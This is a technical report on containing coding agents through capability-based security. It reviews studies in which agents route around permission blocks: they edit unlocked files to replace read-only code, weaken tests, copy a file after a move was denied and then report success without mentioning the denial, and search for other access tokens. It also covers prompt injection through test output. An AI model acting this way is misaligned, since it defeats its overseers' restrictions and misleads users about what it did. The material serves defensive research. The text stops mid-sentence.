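# Can capability-based security contain coding agents that route around restrictions?

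## Coding agents, ambient authority and capabilities

A coding agent is a language model that reads and changes a codebase by calling tools, typically a file editor and a command shell. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are well-known examples, and all three can run on a developer's own machine. Developers usually restrict them with a permission list, a set of rules about which tools, commands and files the agent may use. When a rule blocks an agent, the agent sometimes finishes the task in a way the rule did not cover.

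Capability-based security is an approach to access control that goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Under this approach, a program such as a coding agent starts with no access and can act only on the resources that someone has given it.

### The agent loop

The model only produces text, and a program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments (for example, the shell tool and a command that lists a directory). The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt as text, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies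 with a message, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

For a request like "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) points out that the harness is the natural place for a check, since only the harness performs any effect. An instruction in the prompt, such as "stay out of the deployment scripts", changes what the model is likely to propose but not which proposals the harness will execute. Anthropic likewise says in its documentation that the harness enforces permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model attempts.

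A refusal also comes back as text, and the agent's loop continues. Permission systems grew up mostly around programs that usually report an error and exit when they get "permission denied", because the programmer wrote only one way of doing the job. A model can produce another way on the spot. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes safeguards for this behavior. In auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions, and each denial goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and calls in a human.

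### Why a shell carries the developer's authority

*ParseGap* (2026) examines eight production coding agents, including Codex and Gemini, all of which pass approved command text to a system shell. Operating systems normally grant permissions by user account, so the programs the shell starts run with the developer's permissions. They can read the developer's files, use saved logins, install packages, rewrite the project's history and reach the network. Anthropic presents this to users as a feature: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

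In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare this to an operating system without its protections. Ring 0 is the processor mode in which the kernel runs, while ordinary programs run in the much less privileged ring 3. An agent has no such division inside it. The user's request, tool output and the contents of downloaded files all reach one model, and whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. Li and colleagues searched current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found sound counterparts for 11 and none for 65, most of which were protections. The name is slightly exaggerated, since the operating system still stops the agent wherever it would stop the developer. But this limits the agent little on a developer's machine, because most of the valuable things are in the developer's account.

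This report uses "authority" in the narrower sense of Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, which distinguishes it from permission. A program's permissions are what it may do directly to things it can access, while its authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but Alice does, and she sends Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file. A list of Bob's permissions would not reveal this, because it also depends on what Alice does.

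### The access matrix, and what it hides

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in `src/cart.py`, part of an online shop. The agent is not allowed to change `deploy/`, which holds the scripts and settings that put the shop online, or to touch production, the live system. The machine has a shell, the version-control program git, and a deployment token in the developer's home directory. The token is a string of characters that lets anyone who presents it publish a new version of the shop.

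The standard way to write down who may do what is the access matrix of Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. It has a row for each domain (roughly, each program or user that can act) and a column for each object that needs protection. The entry $A_{d,x}$ is the set of operations that domain $d$ may perform on object $x$. For the shop, the developer might want this:

| | `src/cart.py` | `deploy/` | deployment token |
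|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own shell | read, write | read, write | read |
| Agent | read, write | read | none |
| Test runner that the agent starts | read | none | none |

Most cells are empty in a real system, so nobody stores the whole table. A system can instead store each column with its object. The `deploy/` column then becomes an access-control list, which records who may do what to that directory. Or the system can store each row with its domain. The agent's row then becomes a capability list, which lets it read and write `src/cart.py`, read `deploy/`, and do nothing else.

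Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the choice between access-control lists and capability lists is more than bookkeeping, largely because their references point in opposite directions. Many people had long thought otherwise, since on paper both hold the same information. An access-control list sits with the resource and refers to users. A program that needs the resource must therefore name it some other way, usually by file path, and the system then checks separately whether the program may use it. An entry in a capability list points from the program to the resource, so the same reference can both name the resource and grant permission to use it. The table has no place to record this difference.

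Norm Hardy, an architect of the capability operating system KeyKOS, put the principle as "don't separate designation from authority", a maxim that Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by software developers, calls useful mainly to people who already understand it. Miller and Shapiro have a more helpful illustration, from two Unix commands that both copy a file:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names. To turn them into files, the program needs the power to open any file the user might have named, which means all the user's files.
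- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the shell open both files first and pass the program two open connections, called file descriptors. Those two descriptors are all the authority the job requires.

In practice `cat` also runs with the user's full authority, so it is not yet any safer than `cp`. The example shows only that `cat`, unlike `cp`, could do its work without that authority.

The matrix also assumes that the system can distinguish between its rows. Under ordinary Unix permissions, all three programs in the table above run under the same user account, so the system applies a single row to them, the developer's. In 2003, Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no access-control-list system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. Finer mechanisms exist now, but someone has to set them up. By default, a command that an agent starts on a laptop has the developer's permissions.

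### Ambient authority, capabilities and the things that check them

Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself if it recognises the person walking up. A Unix program opens a file by giving its name, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. A program with ambient authority can therefore use anything the account can access just by naming it, and language models are very good at coming up with names.

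A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and permits certain operations on it. A program cannot create a capability by guessing or typing a string; it has to receive one from something that already holds it. A file descriptor is close to a capability. Whether the approach works depends on the exact rules by which references spread.

Attenuation means making a weaker capability from a stronger one, never the reverse. Bouras and colleagues give this a compact form for coding agents. They write a capability as a pair of an effect type (read, write or execute) and a test $\varphi$ that accepts or rejects the arguments of a call. A capability with test $\varphi'$ is no broader than one with test $\varphi$ if the effect type is the same and

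$$\forall a.\ \varphi'(a) \Rightarrow \varphi(a),$$

so that every call the new capability accepts, the old one would have accepted too. Permission to write anywhere under `src/` can shrink to permission to write `src/cart.py`. No operation turns the second back into the first.

A reference monitor checks every action before it happens. James Anderson set out the usual criteria in the 1970s: the monitor must be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, and simple enough to verify. Li and colleagues apply these criteria to rules written in a prompt, which meet none of them. The permission check in a harness comes closer because it is code outside the model. How close depends on whether every effect passes through it, and a shell command can start a long chain of effects after a single check. A reference monitor need not involve capabilities in the strict sense. Bouras and colleagues describe their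 design as a monitor, not an object-capability system (one where the only way to act on something is to hold a reference to it), because the model still names resources by strings and the harness looks up the answer in a table.

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a process and everything the process starts. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that in Claude Code, permissions control when the agent asks for approval, while the sandbox controls what a subprocess can access. The sandbox is off by default, according to the slides. When it is on, Anthropic's documentation says the default limits allow writing in the working directory and everything below it, and reading across the whole computer except for certain denied directories. In the shop's case, `deploy/` stays writable until someone adds it as an exception, and the token may well stay readable. A sandbox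 reduces ambient authority, but what remains is still available to any program inside the sandbox that can name it.

### An attacked agent and an agent nobody attacked

Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the agent reads, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Bouras and colleagues describe a compromised test file that prints an official-looking note into the test output, saying that a signing key has changed and the build needs the new value in a certain source file. The new value is the attacker's, and with it in place the attacker could forge login tokens. The edit doesn't look forbidden, because it changes an ordinary source file. Bouras and colleagues trust only the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. They treat everything from the repository or from command output as untrusted, including the project's instruction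 files, since any contributor can change those. *ParseGap* assumes a stronger attacker, who also controls symbolic links (file names that lead to other files), git's internal data and local scripts inside the project.

The other threat involves no attacker. Anthropic's account of auto mode describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another case, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as an authorization problem, since users rarely list what is off-limits and the agent has to infer it. The paper counts only tasks that the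 agent could have completed without overstepping. The token in the shop example is also realistic. In *SNARE* (2026), all four pairings of agent and model exposed production credentials during a harmless request to migrate a database.

Overeagerness includes deleting more files than the user meant, but the important case for containment is an agent that treats a restriction as just another obstacle, like a missing package. A filter for malicious text cannot catch this, because there is none. In other respects, such an agent is probably less of a threat than an attacker, who chooses the target and can prepare the repository in advance. The agent has no target beyond the task and presumably stops looking for workarounds once the tests pass. Limiting what the agent can reach applies equally to both threats, without anyone having to determine which one is present.

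### What "do not edit deploy/" leaves open

The obvious precaution in the shop example is a rule in the harness that denies edits to `deploy/`. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, such a rule covers the built-in editing tools, the file commands that the harness recognises in shell text, and the targets of output redirection. That is more than a naive filter would catch. It still leaves a good deal of authority in place:

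- Programs that open files themselves, such as a script in Python, are outside the rule. The account keeps its write permission on `deploy/`. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI: the checks sit in individual tools and not in the process, so a write that the file tool refuses can go through the shell.
- Extra tools often come from separate server programs with their own access to the disk. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and that such servers have to enforce their own limits. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), which is about keeping a file from being read, lists fifteen routes to the protected contents. Its permission rules missed a read through a tool server, and they allowed a build step that reads the file as part of its work.
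- Git keeps its own copy of everything in `deploy/` and can change the directory without an "edit" in the harness's sense. With the developer's saved login it can also change the team's shared copy, and in many companies an automatic pipeline deploys from there.
- The tests execute project code. Bouras and colleagues point out that pytest, a common Python test runner, imports the project's modules. Whatever the agent writes into `src/cart.py` therefore runs with the account's authority as soon as the tests do, and the task requires both steps.
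- The deployment token has nothing to do with `deploy/`. The production servers check the token, and a rule about a local directory has no bearing on who can present it.

The rule is tool-scoped, meaning that it bars particular tools and commands from doing something. The developer wanted an effect-scoped rule, which bars a result regardless of the tool that produces it. The result that mattered most was a change to production, and the directory was only a stand-in for that.

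One can now put the question exactly. Let $N$ be the effects the task needs, $H$ the effects that would count as harm, and $R$ everything the agent can bring about through any sequence of tool calls, including effects that other programs produce on its behalf. Containment requires

$$N \subseteq R \quad \text{and} \quad R \cap H = \varnothing.$$

$R$ is a matter of authority, not permission, and it does not depend on what the model is inclined to do. The question is whether the harm can be made unreachable, whatever the agent tries, while the task stays possible. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, since an agent with no tools cannot cause the harm and an agent with an unrestricted shell can still do the task.

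$N$ may be small for a repair like this one. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents Ark, a research prototype that works on a temporary copy of the project. Its file tools reject paths outside the copy, and its test tool runs one fixed command, pytest, so the model never chooses a command. Fixing `src/cart.py` should need little more than these tools. But pytest still executes whatever code the copy contains, and Ark's path checks don't cover files that a test opens itself. If the test process runs under the developer's account, then granting "run the tests" puts `deploy/`, the home directory and the token back into $R$.

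## What agents do when a permission rule blocks them

The rule against editing `deploy/` leaves other routes to the directory open, but this matters only if agents use them. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often they do. The rates range from 0 to 100%, and much of the variation comes from the wording the agent sees around a refusal, so this section first looks at how the main products refuse actions.

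### Permission rules in three products

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all sort tool calls into three outcomes: run the call, ask the user, or refuse. The details differ, as documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Rules* and Google's *Policy engine* set out:

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | allow, ask, deny | allow, prompt, forbidden | allow, ask_user, deny |
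| What a rule matches | a tool name, a file path, or a pattern over the command text | the first words of a command that would run outside the sandbox | a tool name, or a pattern over the call's arguments |
| When rules conflict | deny beats ask, ask beats allow | the most restrictive wins | the highest priority number wins |
| Free text the model may see with a refusal | the user's comment, if any | the rule's justification | the rule's denial message |

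By default, Google's Gemini CLI reads files freely but asks before it writes a file or runs a shell command. Claude Code, in its manual mode, runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking and prompts for most others. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule for later sessions in the same repository. Codex relies more on an operating-system sandbox around commands. For local automation, OpenAI describes a lower-risk preset that lets Codex write in the project and request approval when it needs more access.

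A permission prompt needs someone to answer it, so Gemini CLI treats "ask" as "deny" when it runs without a user present. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, found similar behaviour in Claude Code, where prompts from background sub-agents turn into denials. The less supervision an agent has, the more refusals it will meet. Claude Code's auto mode avoids some of these refusals by having a classifier decide. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also runs its own test of the classifier, cites Anthropic's figures that it blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and lets through 17% of those it should stop.

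All these rules amount to access-control lists in a policy file, with the agent as the unstated subject. They are weaker than an operating system's access-control lists in one respect, because a read-only setting on a file applies whichever program opens it, while a command rule only matches the text of a command. Anthropic says that a rule for the shell tool covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program", because a differently written command can start the same program. Codex splits a simple chain of commands and checks each part, but it checks a script that contains variables, redirection or loops as a single command.

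When a deny rule names a whole tool, Claude Code and Gemini CLI remove that tool from the model's context, so the agent gets no refusal to react to. This is closer to capability-based security, since the agent has no reference to the tool. But if the agent still has a shell, it can often use it to access the same resources.

### CircumEval: a locked file and a failing test

CircumEval, an evaluation from 2026, tests about the simplest restriction there is, a read-only file. It plants small bugs in FastAPI, a popular Python web framework, and asks a coding agent to get a failing test to pass. There are eight tasks of two kinds:

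- **Source locked (five tasks).** The file with the bug is read-only. The tests are editable and assert the correct behaviour.
- **Test locked (three tasks).** The agent can edit the buggy source, but the test file is read-only and asserts the buggy behaviour. A correct fix makes the test fail.

Neither kind of task can be completed within the permissions. The request reads like an ordinary bug report and does not mention the lock, so the agent finds out when a write fails. The agent should then do whatever the permissions allow and tell the user which file is locked and what change that file needs.

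The evaluation ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, with the harnesses' own system prompts, 30 times per task. It counted a circumvention only if the agent worked around the lock and the relevant test then passed. With the source locked, the circumvention rates were 100% for Opus, 89% for Sonnet and 99% for GPT-5.4. With the test locked, they were 40%, 66% and 94%. One plausible reason for the lower rates with the test locked is that the agent can still fix the bug in the source and report partial success, whereas with the source locked it must either work around the lock or report failure.

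The agents never broke the file protection. The protected files belonged to the administrator account, the operating system also marked them as immutable, and the agents had no administrator rights. In nearly every run, the agent first tried to remove the protection, and the operating system blocked the attempt. The agent then made its change somewhere unprotected, typically in another file that affected what the tests loaded.

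In the notation of the previous section, $R$ contained no write to the locked file but still contained many ways to change how the program behaved under test. The lock therefore worked if $H$ was a change to the file's contents, but not if $H$ was unreviewed code running in place of the locked code. Such code can also be hard to notice. One type of workaround changed only files that git ignores, so CircumEval's first scorer, which relied on git, missed it completely. A developer who reviewed the agent's changes in git would have missed it too.

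Most of the workarounds corrected the bug. In a smaller share, the agent weakened the tests, either by changing an expected result so that the faulty output passed or by disabling a neighbouring test that had started to fail. CircumEval classifies these as reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the job. The headline rates include both kinds of workaround, although they are very different outcomes for a user and point to different gaps in the restriction. In the source-locked tasks, the failing test was writable, so an agent that weakened it used a permission it had, and a stronger lock on the source would not have prevented that.

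### Six ways of asking

CircumEval also varied the request. The table gives circumvention rates first with the source locked, then with the test locked. Each task had 30 runs with the plain request and 10 with each of the others.

| Request | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bug report | 100% / 40% | 89% / 66% | 99% / 94% |
| Pasted error log, "can you fix this?" | 98% / 20% | 94% / 20% | 10% / 0% |
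| Bug report, plus "Don't edit read only files" | 100% / 3% | 100% / 10% | 46% / 27% |
| Bug report, plus a ban on gaining access and creating workarounds | 24% / 0% | 22% / 3% | 94% / 33% |
| The same ban, plus an instruction to report and stop | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Bug report, plus an instruction to stop and report if the file is read-only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The short warning had no effect on the two Claude models when the source was locked. Their transcripts suggest they took it literally, reasoning that they were only arranging for other code to run, not editing the read-only file. The longer ban sharply lowered their workaround rates but raised GPT-5.4's from 46% to 94%. The ban's wording was slightly ambiguous, and in some runs the agent took it to mean that it should leave the file alone and create a workaround instead.

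Only an instruction to stop and report brought the rate to zero for every model on both kinds of task. It likely worked because it made stopping a way to complete the task, whereas an agent that stops under a plain request has failed. This fits how developers train coding agents, with heavy rewards for passing tests and probably few for correctly giving up.

A smaller replication on Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, used four tasks with 20 runs each. The Claude models circumvented the lock in 80 to 100% of runs on every task. GPT-5.4 circumvented it in 95% of runs on one task and never on the other three. The behaviour therefore also occurs outside FastAPI, though GPT-5.4's rate on a given task looks hard to predict.

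### Is a read-only file a fault or a prohibition?

The agents' behavior has a reasonable defense. A permission error inside a developer's own project is often a misconfiguration, perhaps because an earlier program created the file under the wrong account. The developer has asked for a fix, and the agent has no indication that anyone locked the file on purpose. On this view, CircumEval measured persistence against an unexplained obstacle, and users want some of that persistence.

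In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 43 scenarios they wrote in six domains, including files, payments, and code and deployment. In each scenario, a user asks for something, the agent's first tool call fails, and a second tool could achieve exactly the same effect. The failure message either states that the host denied the call under its policy, reports a technical fault, or gives no reason. The host is the application running the agent, which for a coding agent is the harness. Switching to the second tool is a bypass if the host denied the call, but a legitimate recovery if there was a technical fault.

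The main study covered nine low-cost models in 23,056 runs. On the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests, every model switched less often after an explicit denial than after a fault, by 9 to 50 percentage points. When a failure had no stated reason, the rates were within 9 points of those for a stated fault. This supports the reply to CircumEval, because a bare operating system error also comes with no reason, and models seem to try to recover by default. It would therefore help to tell the agent when a read-only file is meant as a boundary.

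The reply has limits. Both Claude models worked around the locked source every time, despite CircumEval's short warning that read-only files were off-limits. In Lian and colleagues' study, the models bypassed an explicit denial in 3 to 30% of runs without any encouragement. Even if the agent made an honest mistake about the lock, the unreviewed code still ran.

### How a helpful error message undoes a denial

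Tool developers often put recovery hints in error messages, such as a suggestion to use another tool if this one is unavailable. Lian and colleagues added one such sentence to the failure messages and changed nothing else. The table shows how often each model used the second tool to achieve the effect on the ordinary requests.

| Model | Denial, no hint | Denial, with hint | Fault, no hint | Fault, with hint |
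|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 29% | 100% | 38% | 99% |
| kimi-k2.6 | 30% | 88% | 67% | 95% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 22% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| gpt-5-nano | 15% | 77% | 65% | 97% |
| gpt-6-luna | 19% | 75% | 53% | 94% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 3% | 72% | 17% | 95% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 4% | 46% | 21% | 84% |
| kimi-k3 | 18% | 17% | 55% | 62% |
| deepseek-flash | 6% | 3% | 27% | 43% |

For seven of the nine models, the hint raised the bypass rate from 3–30% to 46–100%. The other two resisted it, but they also recovered less often from real faults, so no model combined few bypasses with many recoveries. Severity made little difference to the bypass rate with a hint, which across all nine models was 62% for high-risk actions, such as making a storage bucket public or turning off secret scanning on a payments repository, and 60% for medium-risk ones. The rate was lowest in code and deployment, at 53%.

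The main study simulated its tools and scripted the conversation up to the failure. Four of the models were also tested planning every call themselves. With a hint, gpt-4o-mini bypassed the denial in 91% of runs, gpt-6-luna in 77%, gpt-5.4-nano in 55% and deepseek-flash in 13%. These rates count only runs in which the model reached the denial before using the other tool. The models are cheap, and some ran with reasoning switched off, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the strongest coding agents.

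Denial messages commonly include hints about what to do instead. OpenAI advises people who write a "forbidden" rule for Codex to name a recommended alternative in the justification when appropriate. Its example, using one text-search program instead of another, is harmless because such a rule only expresses a preference. But security rules use the same field. Google also sends a rule's denial message to the model. Lian and colleagues collected 403 distinct denial messages from public Gemini CLI policies and found that at least 62 pointed to another way of continuing the task. One policy blocked two download programs to stop outbound traffic, but its denial message listed where the agent could make network requests instead.

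### Rules about a tool and rules about an effect

A rule that names one tool has a gap even when no hint is present. Lian and colleagues showed this with real software, connecting OpenAI's framework for building agents to a standard file server with separate tools for moving, copying and writing files. The user asked the agent to put a customer list into a folder that an outside vendor collects every night, which the organisation's policy forbade. The experimenters enforced the policy in two ways:

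- **Tool-scoped:** the host refused to move files into the vendor folder.
- **Effect-scoped:** the host refused every tool that could write into the vendor folder.

Under the tool-scoped rule, gpt-4o-mini respected the denial in all 10 runs that had no hint. With a hint, it put the file in the folder in 9 of 10 runs. The hint suggested the writing tool, but in all nine runs the agent used the copying tool, which neither the hint nor the rule mentioned. The hint seems to have worked more as a sign that the goal was still achievable than as an instruction. In each of those runs, the agent told the user that the task had succeeded and did not mention the denial. The log would contain a refused call followed by a permitted one, and nothing in it would look obviously wrong.

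The other two models exposed a more basic problem, which was that the rule's author had not anticipated a direct copy. In 20 runs each, gpt-5.4-nano copied the file directly in 15 and gpt-6-luna in 6. They had not tried to move it first, so they received no denial and were not evading one. In the nine runs where these models did receive the denial, neither put the file in the folder.

Under the effect-scoped rule, the file never reached the folder in 60 runs, and the agents still completed 7 to 10 of every 10 runs in which the obstacle was a storage fault. The agents did keep trying after the rule blocked them. gpt-4o-mini attempted a copy in all 10 runs after the refused move and the hint, and the host refused every attempt.

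The effect-scoped rule worked because the file server had a short, fixed list of tools, so the experimenters could cover every one that wrote to the folder. A coding agent with a shell has no such list, as the many routes into `deploy/` showed. Existing policies leave many such routes open. In Lian and colleagues' sample of public Gemini CLI policies, 437 of 468 deny rules for the shell match a command prefix or pattern. One such policy's author tested an earlier deny list against 145 bypass cases of their own, and 94 got through. An effect-scoped rule for a shell has to be enforced closer to the resource, for instance by an operating-system sandbox that covers every process the shell starts.

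### A host that remembers what it denied

Lian and colleagues also tested defences that leave the model unchanged. The host can distinguish denials from faults, so it can omit hints from denials and keep them in fault messages. It can also record each denied effect and refuse any later call that would produce it. Their formal goal is that no call that runs after step $t$ may produce an effect in $D_t$, the set of effects that the host has denied up to step $t$.

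The experimenters compared these defences on four models, using failure messages that contained a hint. Bypass rates are for the 24 high-risk scenarios, and recovery means finishing an ordinary, permitted task after a fault.

| Defence | High-risk bypass | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| System-prompt rule against reaching a denied result another way | 39% | 71% |
| Second model that reviews each call after the failure | 7% | 9% |
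| Remove hints from denials only | 18% | 82% |
| Remember denied effects | 0% | 81% |
| Remove hints from denials and remember denied effects | 0% | 82% |

The reviewing model stopped most bypasses but also blocked 88% of the calls it reviewed after a fault. It had only the same text as the agent, and it was a small model, gpt-4o-mini, so a stronger reviewer might do better. Removing hints from denials achieved most of the benefit with almost no downside. Adding the memory reduced the high-risk bypass rate to zero, and recovery was 82%, compared with 83% without a defence.

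As Lian and colleagues acknowledge, the zero follows from the design, because the host refuses every call that reaches a denied effect. This requires the host to recognise the effect, which it could do in the experiment because each scenario came with a test that checked a call's arguments to determine whether the call reached the effect. Such a test is easy to write for a file server with a few tools. For a shell command that runs the shop's test suite, the host would have to determine in advance whether any code in the project writes to `deploy/`, which it can't do from the text of the command.

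The memory also starts out empty and applies to an effect only after the host has denied that effect once, so it would not have stopped the direct copies that gpt-5.4-nano and gpt-6-luna made under the tool-scoped rule. Claude Code's limits on repeated denials in auto mode have a similar weakness. They catch an agent that is refused repeatedly, but a workaround that succeeds on the first attempt is a permitted call and doesn't count toward the limits.

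### Newer models behind limits they were not told about

CircumEval's three models are several releases old. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, including three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The study ran twelve pairings of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with three trials per task at each of three levels of restriction. At the strictest level, the agent had no administrator rights, could write only to a few directories, and could reach only 205 approved internet domains plus its own model provider. The operating system and a network proxy enforced these limits on every process. The agent received no explanation of the limits and saw an ordinary runtime error when it hit one.

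The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable under the strictest policy, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that ended early barely rose, from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. About a third of the runs with usable records (675 of 2,051) hit at least one block. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections. To find out why costs rose, Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs of GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex on two tasks. In 97% of them, the agent had abandoned the blocked path and built a substitute, for example by compiling a tool from source or finding replacement data. The median cost per run roughly tripled.

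The result suggests that newer agents still respond to an unexplained refusal by looking for another way, which is the tendency CircumEval measured. It isn't evidence that newer models break rules more often, because the study measured the drawbacks of the limits rather than their effectiveness as security, and many of the workarounds were acceptable. For example, an agent that is blocked from one download site and fetches the same package from an approved site has followed the policy. How much harm an agent can do by looking for another way depends on what the alternatives let it reach.

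The restrictions also affected the twelve pairings differently. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but it cost 167% more to run, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and it cost 21% more. Seven of the tasks had no solution that complied with the strictest policy. For these tasks, in the previous section's terms, the policy had removed part of $N$, the effects the task needs, as well as part of $H$.

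### Boundaries that nobody wrote down

A permission rule blocks only the actions someone thought to forbid. *Overeager Coding Agents* tests how agents behave when no rule applies and they have to infer the limit. Each of its 500 scenarios combines an ordinary request with some traps. In one example, the agent is asked to clean up a directory that holds both temporary files and the only copy of the production credentials. A script checks the agent's tool calls and the changed files to see whether it triggered a trap. To ensure that the traps distinguish careful agents from careless ones, the experimenters first simulated cautious, moderate and overeager behaviour on every scenario, using scripted actions. They kept a scenario only if the cautious behaviour triggered fewer traps than the overeager behaviour.

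Stating the scope of the user's consent in the prompt made agents much less overeager on a hand-picked set of 76 scenarios. In Claude Code, removing the paragraph that stated it raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are probably upper estimates of the effect, which shrank to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 when the experimenters varied other features of the scenarios at the same time.

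The harness affected how often agents were overeager more than the model did. On the full benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before it continues. The agents ran with their permission checks disabled, so the results don't show how Claude Code performs with permission prompts on. The harnesses also differ in their system prompts and tools, so asking may not explain the whole gap. The scoring was also a bit too strict. In a sample that people re-checked, about a quarter of the runs marked overeager were not, all because of one faulty type of trap.

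Later benchmarks report rates of the same order of magnitude. *SNARE*, a follow-up that searches for scenarios likely to provoke overeager behaviour, reports it in 19.51% of benign tasks across four agents and five models. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) covers agents more generally, using 286 tasks based on real incidents, and finds that they exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning effort did not consistently reduce this, though asking the user before finishing could. Agents overstepped more under harmless pressures in the situation than under malicious injected instructions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests one such pressure by offering a permitted but laborious route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut in each of its 648 samples.

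### What a 3% rate means over many denials

The lowest bypass rate without a hint in Lian and colleagues' study was 3%, for gpt-5.4-nano. Suppose a coding agent reroutes after a fraction $p$ of denials, independently each time. Over $n$ denials, the expected number of reroutes is $np$, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.03$, 1,000 denials lead to about 30 reroutes, and the chance of at least one reroute exceeds one half after 23 denials. If a team's agents run 100 tasks a day and a third of those tasks meet one denial each, that is roughly one reroute a day. Most may well be harmless. Better behaviour lowers the risk by reducing $p$, but it doesn't limit what a single reroute can do, which depends on the authority left in $R$.

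In CircumEval, no model circumvented a block in its 160 runs under the two prompts that told it to stop and report. If the runs were independent, each model's true rate could be as high as about 1.9% at the 95% confidence level, or 19 reroutes per 1,000 denials. The instruction is still well worth including, because it adds only one sentence to the prompt and removed a behaviour that was otherwise close to universal on some tasks.

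The 3% figure also covers only what happens after a denial. With the tool-scoped rule on the vendor folder, the same gpt-5.4-nano put the customer list there in 15 of 20 runs, and the host had not denied it anything in any of those 15.

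## How authority spreads in an object-capability system

An object-capability system limits the damage from a single workaround through its rules for passing references. Miller (2006) sets out these rules in full in *Robust Composition*.

Everything in an object-capability system is an object, which is a piece of code together with the references it holds to other objects. (In the access matrix, "object" meant the thing being protected, but here a running program is an object too.) An object can affect the rest of the system only by sending a message along a reference it holds, and that message can carry references. In the shop example, the agent, the test runner and the `deploy/` directory would all be objects.

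### Four ways to obtain a reference

Miller lists every way in which one object can come to hold a reference to another:

1. By initial conditions: the object already holds the reference when the analysis starts.
2. By parenthood: an object that creates another receives the only reference to it. If the test runner creates a scratch directory, nothing else can use that directory until the runner passes the reference on.
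3. By endowment: an object can give a new object any of the references it holds itself. A harness with a reference to `src/` can create an editor that holds that reference from the start.
4. By introduction: an object that holds references to both the agent and `deploy/` can send the agent a message containing the reference to `deploy/`.

A program can introduce the agent to `deploy/` only if it has references to both. Without a reference to the agent, even the program that created the directory can't share it with the agent. In Unix, by contrast, a file's owner can open it to any account on the machine by changing the file's permissions.

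### Why separate groups of objects never join

Draw each object as a point and each reference as an arrow from its holder to its target. Now ignore the directions and divide the drawing into connected groups, so that two objects are in the same group if some chain of arrows links them. No step that the system allows can merge two groups:

- A newly created object joins its creator's group, and its endowments come from its creator, so they lead only to objects in that group.
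- An introduction adds an arrow between two objects that the introducer already had references to, so all three were in one group beforehand.
- Dropping a reference can split a group but not join two.

By induction, groups that are separate at the start stay separate after any number of steps. Miller calls this "only connectivity begets connectivity".

The argument applies no matter how an object chooses its messages, so it covers an agent that tries a million combinations, or one far better at finding workarounds than any current model. CircumEval's agents could try to unlock the protected file, but an agent with no chain of references to a file can't send any message that would even attempt this.

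### The shop as a graph

Real arrangements are seldom fully separate, so it helps to follow the arrows outward from the agent. Let $X_0$ contain only the agent, and let

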